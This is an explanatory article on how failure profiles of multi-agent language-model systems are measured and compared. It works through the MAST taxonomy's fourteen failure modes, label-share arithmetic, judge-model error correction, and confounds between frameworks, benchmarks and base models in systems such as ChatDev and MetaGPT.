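# How the failures of multi-agent language-model systems vary with framework, task and benchmark

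## What a failure profile is and how it is measured

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of language-model agents with separate roles or contexts that exchange messages to complete one task. Developers build such systems to write software, repair bugs, solve mathematics problems and operate everyday apps, hoping that agents that divide the work and check each other will do better than one model working alone. The gain is often small, and many runs fail. Researchers have therefore begun to read the logs, sort the failures into categories and publish the share in each. The best-known scheme is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) and applied to seven open-source systems.

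The resulting figures for one system make up its failure profile, which a developer can use to decide what to repair first. If nearly half of the failures come from agents repeating finished steps, a better final check is probably not the first thing to build. But this only works if the profile was measured on the developer's own system, or if profiles are similar across systems.

### A system, a run and its log

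Cemri and colleagues describe an agent by its prompt, its conversation so far and the actions it can take, such as calling a tool. The base model is the language model the agents run on, for example GPT-4o. Several agents can share one base model and differ only in their prompts. The framework is the software that sets the agents' roles, the order of messages, the tools and the stopping rules. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring success.

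Cemri and colleagues set up three agents on the framework AG2 to solve school mathematics problems, and one short run shows how they work together. A Problem Solver reasons in words, a Coder writes Python, and a Verifier compares their answers and is the only agent that may end the conversation. In the problem, Sara wants a jacket for 120 dollars and two pairs of shoes at 100 dollars each. She has 100 dollars saved and another 50 from babysitting, and she earns 10 dollars each time she mows the lawn. The task is to find how many times she must mow to buy everything. The Problem Solver finds that she is 170 dollars short and answers 17. Under its instructions, the Verifier must see both solutions before giving a verdict, so it calls on the Coder. The Coder's program also prints 17, and the Verifier gives 17 as the final answer.

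The trace is the full log of such a run: every message, the code and its output. This one fits on a page, but the traces used to develop MAST average more than 15,000 lines.

The framework here does not depend on the base model. One could replace GPT-4o and keep the three roles, or keep GPT-4o and let any agent end the conversation. Changing the framework can matter as much as changing the model. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, gave a single agent the same web-search question under two frameworks, with the same model (Gemini 2.5 Flash), the same search tools and the same live web. Under the benchmark's original framework, the agent stopped after three of its twenty permitted steps and answered that it did not know. Under the UniACE framework, it found the right name in five steps. A claim that a model fails a task is therefore incomplete unless it names the framework. The two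 frameworks differed in their prompts, their handling of memory and errors, their answer templates and their rules for finishing. Because all of these changed together, the comparison does not show which one made the difference.

### The fourteen failure modes

Cemri and colleagues count a run as failed when the system does not achieve the task's intended objective. MAST classifies what went wrong during a run into 14 modes, grouped into three categories. The first category is system design, also called specification issues.

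| Category | Failure mode | What the label marks |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 1.1 Disobey task specification | The work breaks a stated requirement of the task |
| System design | 1.2 Disobey role specification | An agent steps outside its assigned role |
| System design | 1.3 Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo a finished step |
| System design | 1.4 Loss of conversation history | An agent drops recent messages and returns to an earlier state |
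| System design | 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | Agents carry on because they do not recognise when to stop |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 2.1 Conversation reset | The dialogue starts over without good reason |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear information when it should ask |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 2.3 Task derailment | Agents drift away from the problem they were given |
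| Inter-agent misalignment | 2.4 Information withholding | An agent has something that others need and does not pass it on |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent contributed |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons its way to one thing and does another |
| Task verification | 3.1 Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete |
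| Task verification | 3.2 No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check covers only part of it |
| Task verification | 3.3 Incorrect verification | A check takes place and fails to validate the result properly |

Each label marks one failure mode in one trace, and a trace can have several labels. In another example from Cemri and colleagues, two agents work out how many more hours a painter needs to finish 12 rooms at 7 hours each, with 5 already painted. The first agent correctly calculates that the remaining 7 rooms need 49 hours, but then subtracts the 35 hours already worked and answers 14. The second agent answers 49. The first agent reviews that solution and agrees with it, rating its confidence in the review at 10 out of 10, but still gives 14 as its final answer. This trace has two labels, one for ignoring another agent's input and one for incorrect verification.

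Successful runs also receive labels. Cemri and colleagues frequently found flawed verification in successful runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, two frameworks that imitate a software company. A label is therefore evidence of a fault, but that fault may not have caused the system to fail the task. MAST deliberately excludes inefficiency alone. In one run, for example, two agents took ten rounds of conversation to fetch ten songs from a playlist when a single call would have been enough.

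Some failure modes cannot occur in some systems. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which applies MAST to agents that can consult a stronger model, points out that several of the inter-agent modes require communication between agents. For example, an agent that never receives advice cannot ignore it. A zero for one of these modes may therefore reflect how the developers connected the agents rather than how well the agents cooperate.

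### Prevalence, rate per trace and share of labels

Published profiles use three different measures, and the differences between them matter a great deal later on. Suppose there are $N$ traces, and let $x_{ik}$ equal 1 if trace $i$ carries the label for mode $k$, and 0 otherwise. The prevalence of a mode is the fraction of traces in which it occurs:

$$\text{prevalence}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_{ik}$$

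The rate per trace of a category $C$ is the average number of its labels in a trace:

$$\text{rate}_C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k \in C} x_{ik}$$

A rate can exceed 1, since one trace may show several modes of the same category. The share of labels divides a category's labels by all labels:

$$\text{share}_C = \frac{\text{rate}_C}{\sum_{C'}\text{rate}_{C'}}$$

Shares can be calculated the same way for individual failure modes. A weakness of this measure is that shares always sum to 100 percent, so a category's share depends on everything else that went wrong. Zhu and colleagues use it for their own failure categories and warn that it describes the distribution of labels, not a proportion of failed runs.

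The following numbers are invented. System B is a repaired version of system A, and each column covers 100 traces.

| Category (invented numbers) | A: labels | A: rate | A: share | B: labels | B: rate | B: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 120 | 1.20 | 60% | 30 | 0.30 | 50% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 60 | 0.60 | 30% | 15 | 0.15 | 25% |
| Task verification | 20 | 0.20 | 10% | 15 | 0.15 | 25% |

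The rate of verification failures fell by a quarter, from 0.20 to 0.15, but their share of all failures rose from 10 to 25 percent because failures in the other two categories fell much more. Someone who saw only the shares might well conclude that the repair had made verification worse.

Real data show the same effect. Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev on two open-weight base models and counted the traces in which each failure mode occurred. Step repetition was almost equally common with both models, occurring in 96 traces with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 97 with CodeLlama-7B, out of what appear to be 100 traces each. But the Qwen traces received 293 labels in all and the CodeLlama traces 801, so step repetition made up 33 percent of the labels for Qwen and only 12 percent for CodeLlama.

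MAST's best-known numbers, the percentages beside the 14 modes in the taxonomy's main figure, are almost certainly shares of all labels. The caption presents them as how frequently each mode appeared in the traces, which sounds like prevalence. But they sum to 100.01, which rounding explains, and prevalences have no reason to sum to 100 when traces can carry several labels. The category totals, 41.77 percent for system design, 36.94 percent for inter-agent misalignment and 21.30 percent for task verification, are also exactly the sums of their modes. If these were fractions of traces, any trace with two system-design faults would count twice in the sum of the modes and once in the category, and the totals would not match. So about 42 of every 100 labels concern system design, but the fraction of runs with such a fault could be a good deal higher or lower.

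Studies also differ in which traces they use. Cemri and colleagues labelled both successful and failed runs, while Zhu and colleagues and *Ask Your Advisor* analysed only failed runs. Leaving out successful runs removes the labels for faults that did not stop a run from succeeding, which can change the shares even when the system is the same. If a study gives each failed run a single main label, a failure type's share of the labels equals its prevalence among those runs.

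### The distance between two profiles

To say that two profiles differ "by a lot" one needs a number. The comparisons in the following sections use half the sum of the absolute differences between shares (statisticians call it the total variation distance):

$$D(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of category or mode $k$ in the two profiles. A distance of 0 means the profiles are identical, and 1 means they have no overlap. For the invented systems above, the shares differ by 10, 5 and 15 percentage points, which add up to 30. The distance is half of that, 15 points or 0.15, so 15 of every 100 labels would have to move to another category to turn one profile into the other.

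The distance ignores rates, so it would still be 0 if one system produced ten times as many labels as another in the same proportions. It also depends on how fine the categories are. The distance over 14 modes can never be smaller than the distance over three categories computed from the same labels, because differences between systems in their shares of individual modes can cancel out within a category. Distances over modes should therefore not be compared directly with distances over categories.

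### How much of a difference is chance

Many profiles rest on a few dozen runs. ProgramDev, the set of programming tasks that Cemri and colleagues wrote for ChatDev and MetaGPT, has 30 problems. If a mode occurs in 6 of 30 traces, its measured prevalence is 20 percent, but the 95 percent interval (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) runs from roughly 10 to 37 percent. A second system with the mode in 10 of 30 traces may be no worse. Even a mode that never appears in 30 traces could have a true prevalence of up to about 11 percent. If the measured prevalence is still 20 percent but comes from 300 traces, the interval narrows to between 16 and 25 percent.

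Chance also inflates distances, since $D$ cannot be negative and two samples almost never match exactly. For two samples of 100 labels each, both drawn from a source with MAST's pooled percentages, the expected distance is about 0.08 over the three categories and about 0.18 over the 14 modes. With 1,000 labels in each sample, these distances fall to roughly a third of those values.

Those figures are probably optimistic, because they rest on the assumption that every label is an independent draw. Cemri and colleagues report correlations of 0.17 to 0.32 between the three categories, so a run that goes wrong in one way is somewhat more likely to go wrong in others. A hundred labels from 20 bad runs therefore carry less information than a hundred labels from 100 runs.

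### How reliable the labels are

More traces do not help if the labels are wrong. Reading thousands of lines per trace by hand is slow, and annotators may disagree at first. In the first round of Cemri and colleagues' test, three annotators labelled five traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.24, on a scale of agreement beyond chance where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. After they rewrote the definitions together, they reached 0.92 and 0.84 on fresh sets of five traces.

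A language model then labelled most of the collection. Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the definitions with some worked examples and compared its labels with the human labels from the third round. Its accuracy was 0.94. Its recall was 0.77, so it missed nearly a quarter of the failures in the human labels. Its precision was 0.833, so about one in six of the failures it marked was wrong.

These three figures determine the rate of false alarms. Let $\pi$ be the fraction of all yes-or-no decisions in which the mode is present. Missed occurrences make up $0.23\pi$ of all decisions and correct marks make up $0.77\pi$. At a precision of 0.833, wrong marks add about $0.154\pi$. Missed occurrences and wrong marks together make up 6 percent of all decisions, so $\pi \approx 0.16$. Wrong marks are therefore about 2.4 percent of all decisions, or close to 3 percent of the cases in which the mode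 is absent.

Three percent sounds harmless, and for common modes it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relation between a true rate $\theta$ and the rate $\hat{p}$ that an imperfect judge reports on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{p}] = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)\,\theta + (1 - q_0)$$

Here $q_1$ is the probability that the judge recognises a real case, and $q_0$ is the probability that it correctly leaves an absent one unmarked. Lee and colleagues consider right and wrong answers, but the same algebra applies to a failure mode that is present or absent. With $q_1 = 0.77$ and $q_0 = 0.97$, a true prevalence of $\theta$ is reported on average as $0.74\,\theta + 0.03$. A mode that occurs in 30 percent of traces is reported in about 25 percent. One that occurs in 1 percent is reported in nearly 4 percent, and about four in five of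 those reports are false. The judge overcounts modes that occur in fewer than about 12 percent of traces and undercounts more common ones, which makes every profile look flatter than it is. The same errors shrink a difference in prevalence between two systems by about a quarter.

One can run the relation backwards and correct for the errors:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

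The correction changes a reported prevalence of 20 percent to 23 percent, and a reported 3 percent to zero. Its accuracy depends on the two error rates, which come from only five traces in the third round, or 70 decisions across the 14 modes. The published figures imply about two false alarms, so a 95 percent interval for the false-alarm rate would run from about 1 to 12 percent. In one of Lee and colleagues' worked cases, which has a less accurate judge, narrowing the interval around a single corrected rate to less than 10 percentage points takes about 200 human-labelled examples.

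The false-alarm rate also cannot be 3 percent for every mode. Ignoring another agent's input accounts for only 0.17 percent of MAST's pooled labels. Even if the average trace carried eight labels, as in the CodeLlama runs of ChatDev, this mode would appear in about 1.4 percent of traces, fewer than false alarms alone should produce at a 3 percent rate. The judge's false-alarm rate for this mode must therefore be below the average, and its rate for some other modes is probably above it. Cemri and colleagues warn that an automatic judge may also confuse modes with similar symptoms, some of which have correlations as high as 0.63. For example, if an agent acts without a fact it needed, another agent may have withheld the fact, the agent may have ignored it, or the fact may have been lost from the conversation history. The first two modes belong to the same category but the third belongs to a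 different one, so even the category shares are not entirely reliable.

When the judge is applied to a new system, the correction still works if a mode becomes more or less common, provided that $q_0$ and $q_1$ stay the same. Whether they do has to be tested, since different agents write different traces. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that evaluators who share one set of error rates across several models justify the choice and report the judge's quality separately for each model they compare. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, had three additional judge models assess the same final responses against the same reference answers, and found that judges may disagree on the finer attribution of failures even with identical definitions. *Ask Your Advisor* checked MAST labels on its own systems, and human reviewers and the automatic judge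 chose the same main label in 35 of 40 traces (87.5 percent). This gives some support for the main label but doesn't provide separate error rates for the 14 modes.

So a difference between two published profiles can come from the sample, the judge or the systems. If it comes from the systems, the cause could be the framework, the kind of task, the benchmark and its scoring rule, or the base model. Studies often change several of these at once. Their effects are then confounded, meaning that we can't tell how much each one changed the profile.

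## Seven open-source systems and the percentages pooled from them

The seven systems in MAST differ in framework, task and benchmark all at once. Cemri and colleagues picked frameworks with different aims, organisation and agent roles, and gave each one the kind of tasks its developers had built it for. This variety helps expose the many kinds of failure that a taxonomy needs, but it also makes it hard to say why one system fails differently from another.

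### How the seven systems divide the work

MetaGPT's agents play the roles of a software company and follow written procedures, each handing its product to the next as on an assembly line. If the first agent misreads a requirement, the mistake can pass through every later stage. ChatDev also imitates a software company, but its agents hold senior and junior roles and complete phases such as design, coding and quality assurance through discussion. This leaves more room for confusion about who decides. Cemri and colleagues saw ChatDev's chief product officer sometimes act as chief executive and settle the product's direction alone. In another ChatDev run, meant to produce a word-guessing game, the programmer went through seven rounds of discussion with other roles and never updated its first draft.

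HyperAgent repairs bugs in existing software using a hierarchy in which a Planner directs three specialists, called Navigator, Editor and Executor. OpenManus, inspired by the closed commercial agent Manus, is also hierarchical.

AppWorld and Magentic-One have a star topology, in which a central agent directs specialists. In AppWorld, each specialist operates one app, such as Gmail or Spotify, and the supervisor depends on it for information about that app. In one run, the supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username should be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and never told the supervisor about the requirement. After a few failed attempts, the supervisor marked the task as failed. Magentic-One handles open-ended work with web pages and files.

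AG2 is a programming library and has no agent organisation of its own. In the first version of the paper, the baseline AG2 system had two agents, a Student and an Assistant that could run Python. The three-agent mathematics system described earlier was a redesign of it. "AG2's failure profile" is therefore the profile of one system built with AG2.

Runs of these seven systems make up MAST-Data, the 1,642 labelled traces that Cemri and colleagues released.

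| Framework | Organisation | Benchmark | Base model | Traces | Percent of all traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 | Set by the developer | GSM-Plus, OlympiadBench, MMLU | GPT-4-series models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 597 | 36.4 |
| MetaGPT | Assembly line | ProgramDev, ProgramDev-v2 | GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama | 430 | 26.2 |
| ChatDev | Hierarchy | ProgramDev, ProgramDev-v2 | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama | 330 | 20.1 |
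| Magentic-One | Star | GAIA | GPT-4o | 195 | 11.9 |
| HyperAgent | Hierarchy | SWE-bench Lite | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30 | 1.8 |
| AppWorld | Star | AppWorld Test-C | GPT-4o | 30 | 1.8 |
| OpenManus | Hierarchy | MMLU (in the agreement study) | GPT-4o | 30 | 1.8 |

The benchmarks have little in common. ProgramDev consists of requests for small programs, such as a two-player chess game or a body mass index calculator. SWE-bench Lite consists of bug reports from real software projects. GSM-Plus contains school mathematics problems altered to make models give wrong answers, OlympiadBench contains competition problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GAIA's questions often require an assistant to search the web or open files, and AppWorld's tasks involve several apps.

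### The profiles and their explanations

Cemri and colleagues compared all seven systems using 30 traces from each, 210 in total. AppWorld suffered from premature termination and OpenManus from step repetition. HyperAgent had two dominant failure modes, step repetition and incorrect verification. The first version of the paper, which covered five systems, also reported fewer inter-agent failures in AG2 than failures of the other two categories. In ChatDev, verification failures were the least common.

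Cemri and colleagues mostly explain the failures by how developers organised the agents. AppWorld's star topology has no predefined workflow, which may make it less obvious when a task is finished. They trace step repetition to rigid turn configurations. If the framework gives an agent a turn after a step is done, the agent may repeat it. The first version of their paper gives a more general account, in which the problem setting influences the topology, communication protocol and conversation handling, and these in turn give each system its own weaknesses.

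The comparison doesn't test any of these explanations, though all are plausible and the failed phone login fits the one for AppWorld, since the supervisor gave up while an easy fix was available. AppWorld's tasks need several apps and working logins, so the tasks could also lead agents to give up early. Running Magentic-One, which has the same star topology, on AppWorld's tasks would help to separate the two effects, but MAST-Data has no such runs. Topology alone also can't easily explain the difference between HyperAgent and ChatDev. Both are hierarchies that produce code, yet incorrect verification is a dominant failure in HyperAgent, while ChatDev had relatively few verification failures in the first version. Either "hierarchy" is too coarse a description to predict much, or the task and the base model matter more.

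Cemri and colleagues warn that the systems ran on different tasks, so their results are not directly comparable quantitatively, but say that one can study how failures are distributed within each system. Yet they compare systems when they argue for explicit checks, noting that MetaGPT and ChatDev, which have explicit verifiers, generally show fewer failures than systems without them. Easier tasks could produce the same difference, since MetaGPT and ChatDev were writing programs like Tic-Tac-Toe while HyperAgent was repairing real software. The paper's advice to HyperAgent's developers, to address step repetition and incorrect verification first, is better supported because it doesn't depend on a comparison with another system.

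### Why more runs would not separate the causes

Suppose, generously, that the framework, the benchmark and the base model each add a fixed amount to the rate of some failure category:

$$r = \mu + f + b + m$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, and $f$, $b$ and $m$ are the contributions of the framework, the benchmark and the base model. HyperAgent ran only on SWE-bench Lite and only with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no other framework in the dataset ran on SWE-bench Lite. If its rate were 0.5 above average (an invented figure), $f = 0.5$ with $b = 0$ would fit the data perfectly, and so would $f = 0$ with $b = 0.5$. A thousand more HyperAgent runs of the same kind would make the estimate of the sum very precise but would not separate its parts. AppWorld has the same problem with Test-C.

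Seven frameworks, eight benchmarks and five base models make 280 possible combinations, and MAST-Data covers fewer than 20 of them. Even for AG2, which was run on three benchmarks, the base model changed with the benchmark. Its three large batches are 206 traces on OlympiadBench with GPT-4o, 193 on GSM-Plus with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 168 on MMLU with GPT-4o-mini.

ChatDev and MetaGPT are the clearest exception, because both ran on the same programming tasks with GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama. Subtracting MetaGPT's rate from ChatDev's for the same model cancels $\mu$, $b$ and $m$, leaving only the difference between the frameworks. Real effects may not simply add, since a framework could suit one model and not another, but one can at least detect that by comparing matched runs.

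### How much each system counts in the pool

The pooled percentages depend on how many traces each system contributes. ChatDev and MetaGPT supply 760 of the 1,642 traces, or 46 percent, and adding AG2 brings the share to 83 percent. HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus, whose profiles are described above, together supply 5.5 percent, down from 43 percent in the 210-trace comparison. A change in composition this large could change the pooled percentages even if every system kept the same failure profile.

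The number of traces is also not the real weight. If system $s$ has $n_s$ traces, with $r_s$ labels per trace on average, its weight in the pooled shares is

$$w_s = \frac{n_s r_s}{\sum_{s'} n_{s'} r_{s'}}$$

A system that fails in more ways per run therefore has more weight in the pooled percentages. The 100 ChatDev traces with CodeLlama, an old and weak model, received 801 labels. If all other traces in MAST-Data averaged three labels each, these traces, 6 percent of the total, would supply about 15 percent of the labels. Nobody chose that weight, and it doesn't reflect how many people use ChatDev with CodeLlama.

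### How the headline shares changed between editions

The paper's headline percentages changed across its several editions. The earliest, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, had 18 failure modes in four categories. The later editions all have 14 modes in three categories. Because the categories differ, the earliest edition's percentages cannot be compared with the later ones.

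| Edition | Systems | Traces | System design | Inter-agent misalignment | Task verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (March 2025) | 5 | 151 | 37.17% | 31.41% | 31.41% |
| Version 2 (April 2025) | 7 | over 200 | 41.77% | 36.94% | 21.30% |
| Version 3 | 7 | 1,642 | about 44% | about 32% | about 24% |

Between versions 1 and 2, verification failures fell from nearly a third of all labels to about a fifth. The distance between the two versions' profiles over the three categories is 0.10. This may be because Cemri and colleagues added two systems, Magentic-One and OpenManus, which happened to have fewer verification failures. The published percentages can be used to test this explanation, because one can work out how many labels they came from.

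In version 2, the rarest failure mode has 0.17 percent of the labels. If that is a single label, the total must be near 600, and 601 is the only total in that range that reproduces all 14 percentages. The same reasoning gives 382 labels for version 1.

| Failure mode | Version 1: share | Version 1: labels | Version 2: share | Version 2: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Disobey task specification | 15.2% | 58 | 10.98% | 66 |
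| 1.2 Disobey role specification | 1.57% | 6 | 0.50% | 3 |
| 1.3 Step repetition | 11.5% | 44 | 17.14% | 103 |
| 1.4 Loss of conversation history | 2.36% | 9 | 3.33% | 20 |
| 1.5 Unaware of termination conditions | 6.54% | 25 | 9.82% | 59 |
| 2.1 Conversation reset | 5.50% | 21 | 2.33% | 14 |
| 2.2 Fail to ask for clarification | 2.09% | 8 | 11.65% | 70 |
| 2.3 Task derailment | 5.50% | 21 | 7.15% | 43 |
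| 2.4 Information withholding | 6.02% | 23 | 1.66% | 10 |
| 2.5 Ignored other agent's input | 4.71% | 18 | 0.17% | 1 |
| 2.6 Reasoning-action mismatch | 7.59% | 29 | 13.98% | 84 |
| 3.1 Premature termination | 8.64% | 33 | 7.82% | 47 |
| 3.2 No or incomplete verification | 9.16% | 35 | 6.82% | 41 |
| 3.3 Incorrect verification | 13.61% | 52 | 6.66% | 40 |

Five modes have fewer labels in version 2 than in version 1, although version 2 covers more traces. Labels for ignoring another agent's input fell from 18 to 1, and those for incorrect verification fell from 52 to 40. Adding traces from two new systems can't remove labels, so Cemri and colleagues must also have replaced some of the earlier traces, relabelled them with different results, or both.

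Some traces were probably replaced. In the released data, the dated ChatDev logs for ProgramDev are from 31 March 2025, two weeks after version 1 appeared. It is harder to tell how much relabelling there was. The 14 modes kept their names, and premature termination stayed in the third category even though that category's title no longer includes "termination". But annotators or a judge model can apply the same definition more or less strictly. The correlation between system-design and verification failures fell from 0.52 to 0.17, which either new traces or new labels could explain.

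Over the 14 modes, the distance between versions 1 and 2 is 0.27. Two independent samples of these sizes from the same source would differ by about 0.08, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, even allowing for labels that cluster within traces. Someone choosing repairs from version 1 would have started with the two most common modes, disobeyed task specifications and incorrect verification. In version 2, five weeks later, incorrect verification ranked ninth, and failing to ask for clarification had risen from second-last to third.

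Verification failures fell per trace as well as in share, so the fall in share was not just a result of other categories growing. Version 1 has 120 verification labels in 151 traces, or 0.79 per trace. Version 2 has 128, or 0.61 per trace if its sample was the 210 traces of the seven-system comparison. System-design failures rose from 0.94 to 1.20 per trace between the two versions.

From version 2 to version 3, the categories stayed the same, but the sample grew almost eightfold and its composition changed completely. The shares of the three categories moved by only about 0.05, roughly twice what chance would produce if labels were independent. This stability carries some weight because the systems, tasks and models changed so much, but it is the stability of an average. If one added batch has many verification failures and another has few, the total can stay about the same even though the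 two batches have very different failure profiles.

### The range of failure rates

Cemri and colleagues also report how often each system failed its tasks outright. The failure rates range from 41 to 86.7 percent, which has become one of their most quoted results. Version 3 of the paper gives this range for seven systems, although the supporting chart covers six. The low end depends on which benchmark AG2 ran on.

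| System and benchmark | Failure rate, version 1 | Failure rate, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AG2 on GSM-Plus | 15.2% | – |
| AG2 on OlympiadBench | – | 41.0% |
| MetaGPT on ProgramDev | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| Magentic-One on GAIA | – | 62.0% |
| ChatDev on ProgramDev | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| HyperAgent on SWE-bench Lite | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| AppWorld on Test-C | 86.7% | 86.7% |

In version 1, AG2 failed on only 15.2 percent of the school mathematics problems in GSM-Plus. Version 2 replaced GSM-Plus with OlympiadBench, and the lowest failure rate in the chart became 41 percent. Using the harder benchmark is reasonable, but the range of failure rates then depends on the choice of tests as much as on the quality of the systems. With the GSM-Plus result, the range would be 15.2 to 86.7 percent.

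ChatDev's failure rate alone has an even wider range, from about 10 percent on one set of programming tasks to 75 percent on another. The lower figure comes from version 1, in which Cemri and colleagues also ran ChatDev on HumanEval, OpenAI's set of short programming exercises, and it solved 89.6 percent.

MetaGPT's failure rate rose from 34 to 60 percent between versions of the paper, although both charts label the benchmark ProgramDev. A change in the task set, from 32 tasks to 30, may partly explain the rise. The earlier MetaGPT figure probably rests on a different number of runs, since no whole number of failures out of 32 gives 34.0 percent (11 failures would give 34.4). The gap between MetaGPT and ChatDev shrank from 41 percentage points to less than 7, a difference of two tasks out of 30. Version 2's text still gives ChatDev's failure rate as 75 percent in one place, while its chart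 shows 66.7.

### Whether balanced totals are evidence against bias

In version 2, Cemri and colleagues note that no single category dominates the pooled shares, and they take this as a sign that MAST covers diverse failures and does not reflect biases from specific system designs. The conclusion about coverage is fair, because if one category had received 95 percent of all labels, the other two would have been of little use.

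The part about bias does not follow, because unbalanced systems can average out to a balanced total. Here are three invented systems with the same number of labels each:

| Category (invented numbers) | System A | System B | System C | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 80% | 10% | 10% | 33.3% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 10% | 80% | 10% | 33.3% |
| Task verification | 10% | 10% | 80% | 33.3% |

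The pooled shares are equal across the categories, but they match none of the systems. The distance between any two systems is 0.70. Three systems that each had a third of their labels in every category would give the same pooled column, so the column doesn't show whether the systems are alike. If system A had three times as many labels as each of the others, the pooled share of system-design failures would rise to 52 percent without any change in how the systems fail.

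The balance also depends on how finely the failures are divided. Version 2's categories range from 21 to 42 percent, but its modes range from 0.17 to 17.14 percent. Cemri and colleagues point out that AppWorld and OpenManus have distinct failure profiles, and count this in MAST's favour because the taxonomy captures what is specific to each system. They are right, but these differences are also a reason not to treat the pooled percentages as describing multi-agent systems in general.

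"Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?" gives better evidence that MAST is not tied to the systems it came from. The paper developed the taxonomy on AG2, AppWorld, ChatDev, HyperAgent and MetaGPT, holding out Magentic-One and OpenManus. It then applied the same definitions to traces from Magentic-One on GAIA and OpenManus on MMLU, and reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.84 and 0.92 in the later rounds on familiar systems. The methods section describes this score as agreement between annotators, while another passage reads as if it compared the automatic judge with humans. Under either reading, the definitions were clear enough to use on systems and tasks that had not been used to write them.

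Agreement of this kind says nothing about how common each failure is, however. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that two annotators would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two annotators who give identical labels to every trace have a kappa of 1, whether step repetition occurs in 10 percent of the traces or in 90 percent. They could agree perfectly on both Magentic-One and OpenManus even if the two systems had completely different mixes of failures. The kappa of 0.79 is therefore a good reason to apply MAST's definitions to a new system, but not to expect 42 percent of that system's labels to concern system design.

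## ChatDev and MetaGPT on the same programming tasks

Cemri and colleagues ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on the same 100 programming tasks, called ProgramDev-v2, with the same base models. These runs are the closest thing in MAST-Data to a controlled experiment.

### How each framework passes work along, checks it and stops

ChatDev works through conversations between two agents at a time. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) divides a project into design, coding and testing. Coding is split into writing the program and completing it, and testing into a code review, in which an agent reads the program without running it, and a system test, in which the program runs. In each subtask, one agent gives instructions and the other answers with a solution, but can first ask for details such as the exact name of a missing library. They talk until they agree or reach a limit on the number of turns.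 ChatDev then passes the solution to the next phase without the conversation that led to it.

This still allows familiar faults. Qian and colleagues list role flipping and repeated instructions among the problems of agents that talk in an automated loop, and they wrote prompts to prevent these problems. MAST has a failure mode for each (1.2 and 1.3). And if an agent mentions a requirement in discussion but it is left out of the solution, the next phase won't receive it.

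*MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) describes a framework whose agents exchange documents. A Product Manager writes the requirements, an Architect turns them into file lists and interface definitions, a Project Manager distributes the tasks, an Engineer writes the code and a QA Engineer writes test cases. Each agent publishes its document to a shared pool, subscribes to the kinds of document it needs, and starts only when all of them have arrived. The Engineer also writes and runs unit tests, and corrects the code until they pass or it has used three retries.

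An agent that acts once, on a complete document, has little chance to repeat itself. But the Engineer's tests should catch many errors, so this design gives no obvious reason to expect frequent verification failures.

The MetaGPT runs in MAST-Data may have used a simpler team. MetaGPT's *MultiAgent 101*, a tutorial for developers, builds a team of three agents, SimpleCoder, SimpleTester and SimpleReviewer, and one of these names appears in a MetaGPT trace that Cemri and colleagues print as an example. SimpleCoder writes a function, SimpleTester writes five tests for it, and SimpleReviewer makes one critical comment on the tests. No agent runs the tests, and the work ends after the review because no agent subscribes to the reviewer's comments. This is well within the default limit of five rounds. Such a team would rarely repeat a step and would almost always leave its code unverified. It is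 uncertain whether Cemri and colleagues used this team for all 100 tasks, but if they did, the comparison tested MetaGPT with a much smaller team than the software company in Hong and colleagues' paper.

The developers of both frameworks had already published comparisons that favoured their own. Hong and colleagues say that MetaGPT produces more coherent programs than earlier chat-based systems, and their baselines included ChatDev. Qian and colleagues report that ChatDev did better on their own benchmark, where 88 percent of its programs ran, compared with 41 percent of MetaGPT's. Human judges preferred ChatDev's program in 88 percent of pairs. Tasks that neither team wrote are therefore useful, even if they cannot show which framework is better in general.

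### The comparison with GPT-4o

With GPT-4o as the base model, MetaGPT had 60 to 68 percent fewer system-design and inter-agent failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. Both frameworks attempted the same number of tasks, so their failure counts can be compared directly. Comparing only each category's share of failures could make verification failures look more common in MetaGPT simply because it had fewer failures of other kinds.

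Cemri and colleagues attribute the contrast to the frameworks' architectures, pointing to ChatDev's separate phases for review and testing. This explanation is plausible, and it would fit the tutorial team described above even better, since that team has a tester but never runs a test. But the comparison can't confirm it, because the two frameworks also differ in their prompts, their number of agents and how information moves between agents. Adding a system test to MetaGPT and changing nothing else would test the explanation directly.

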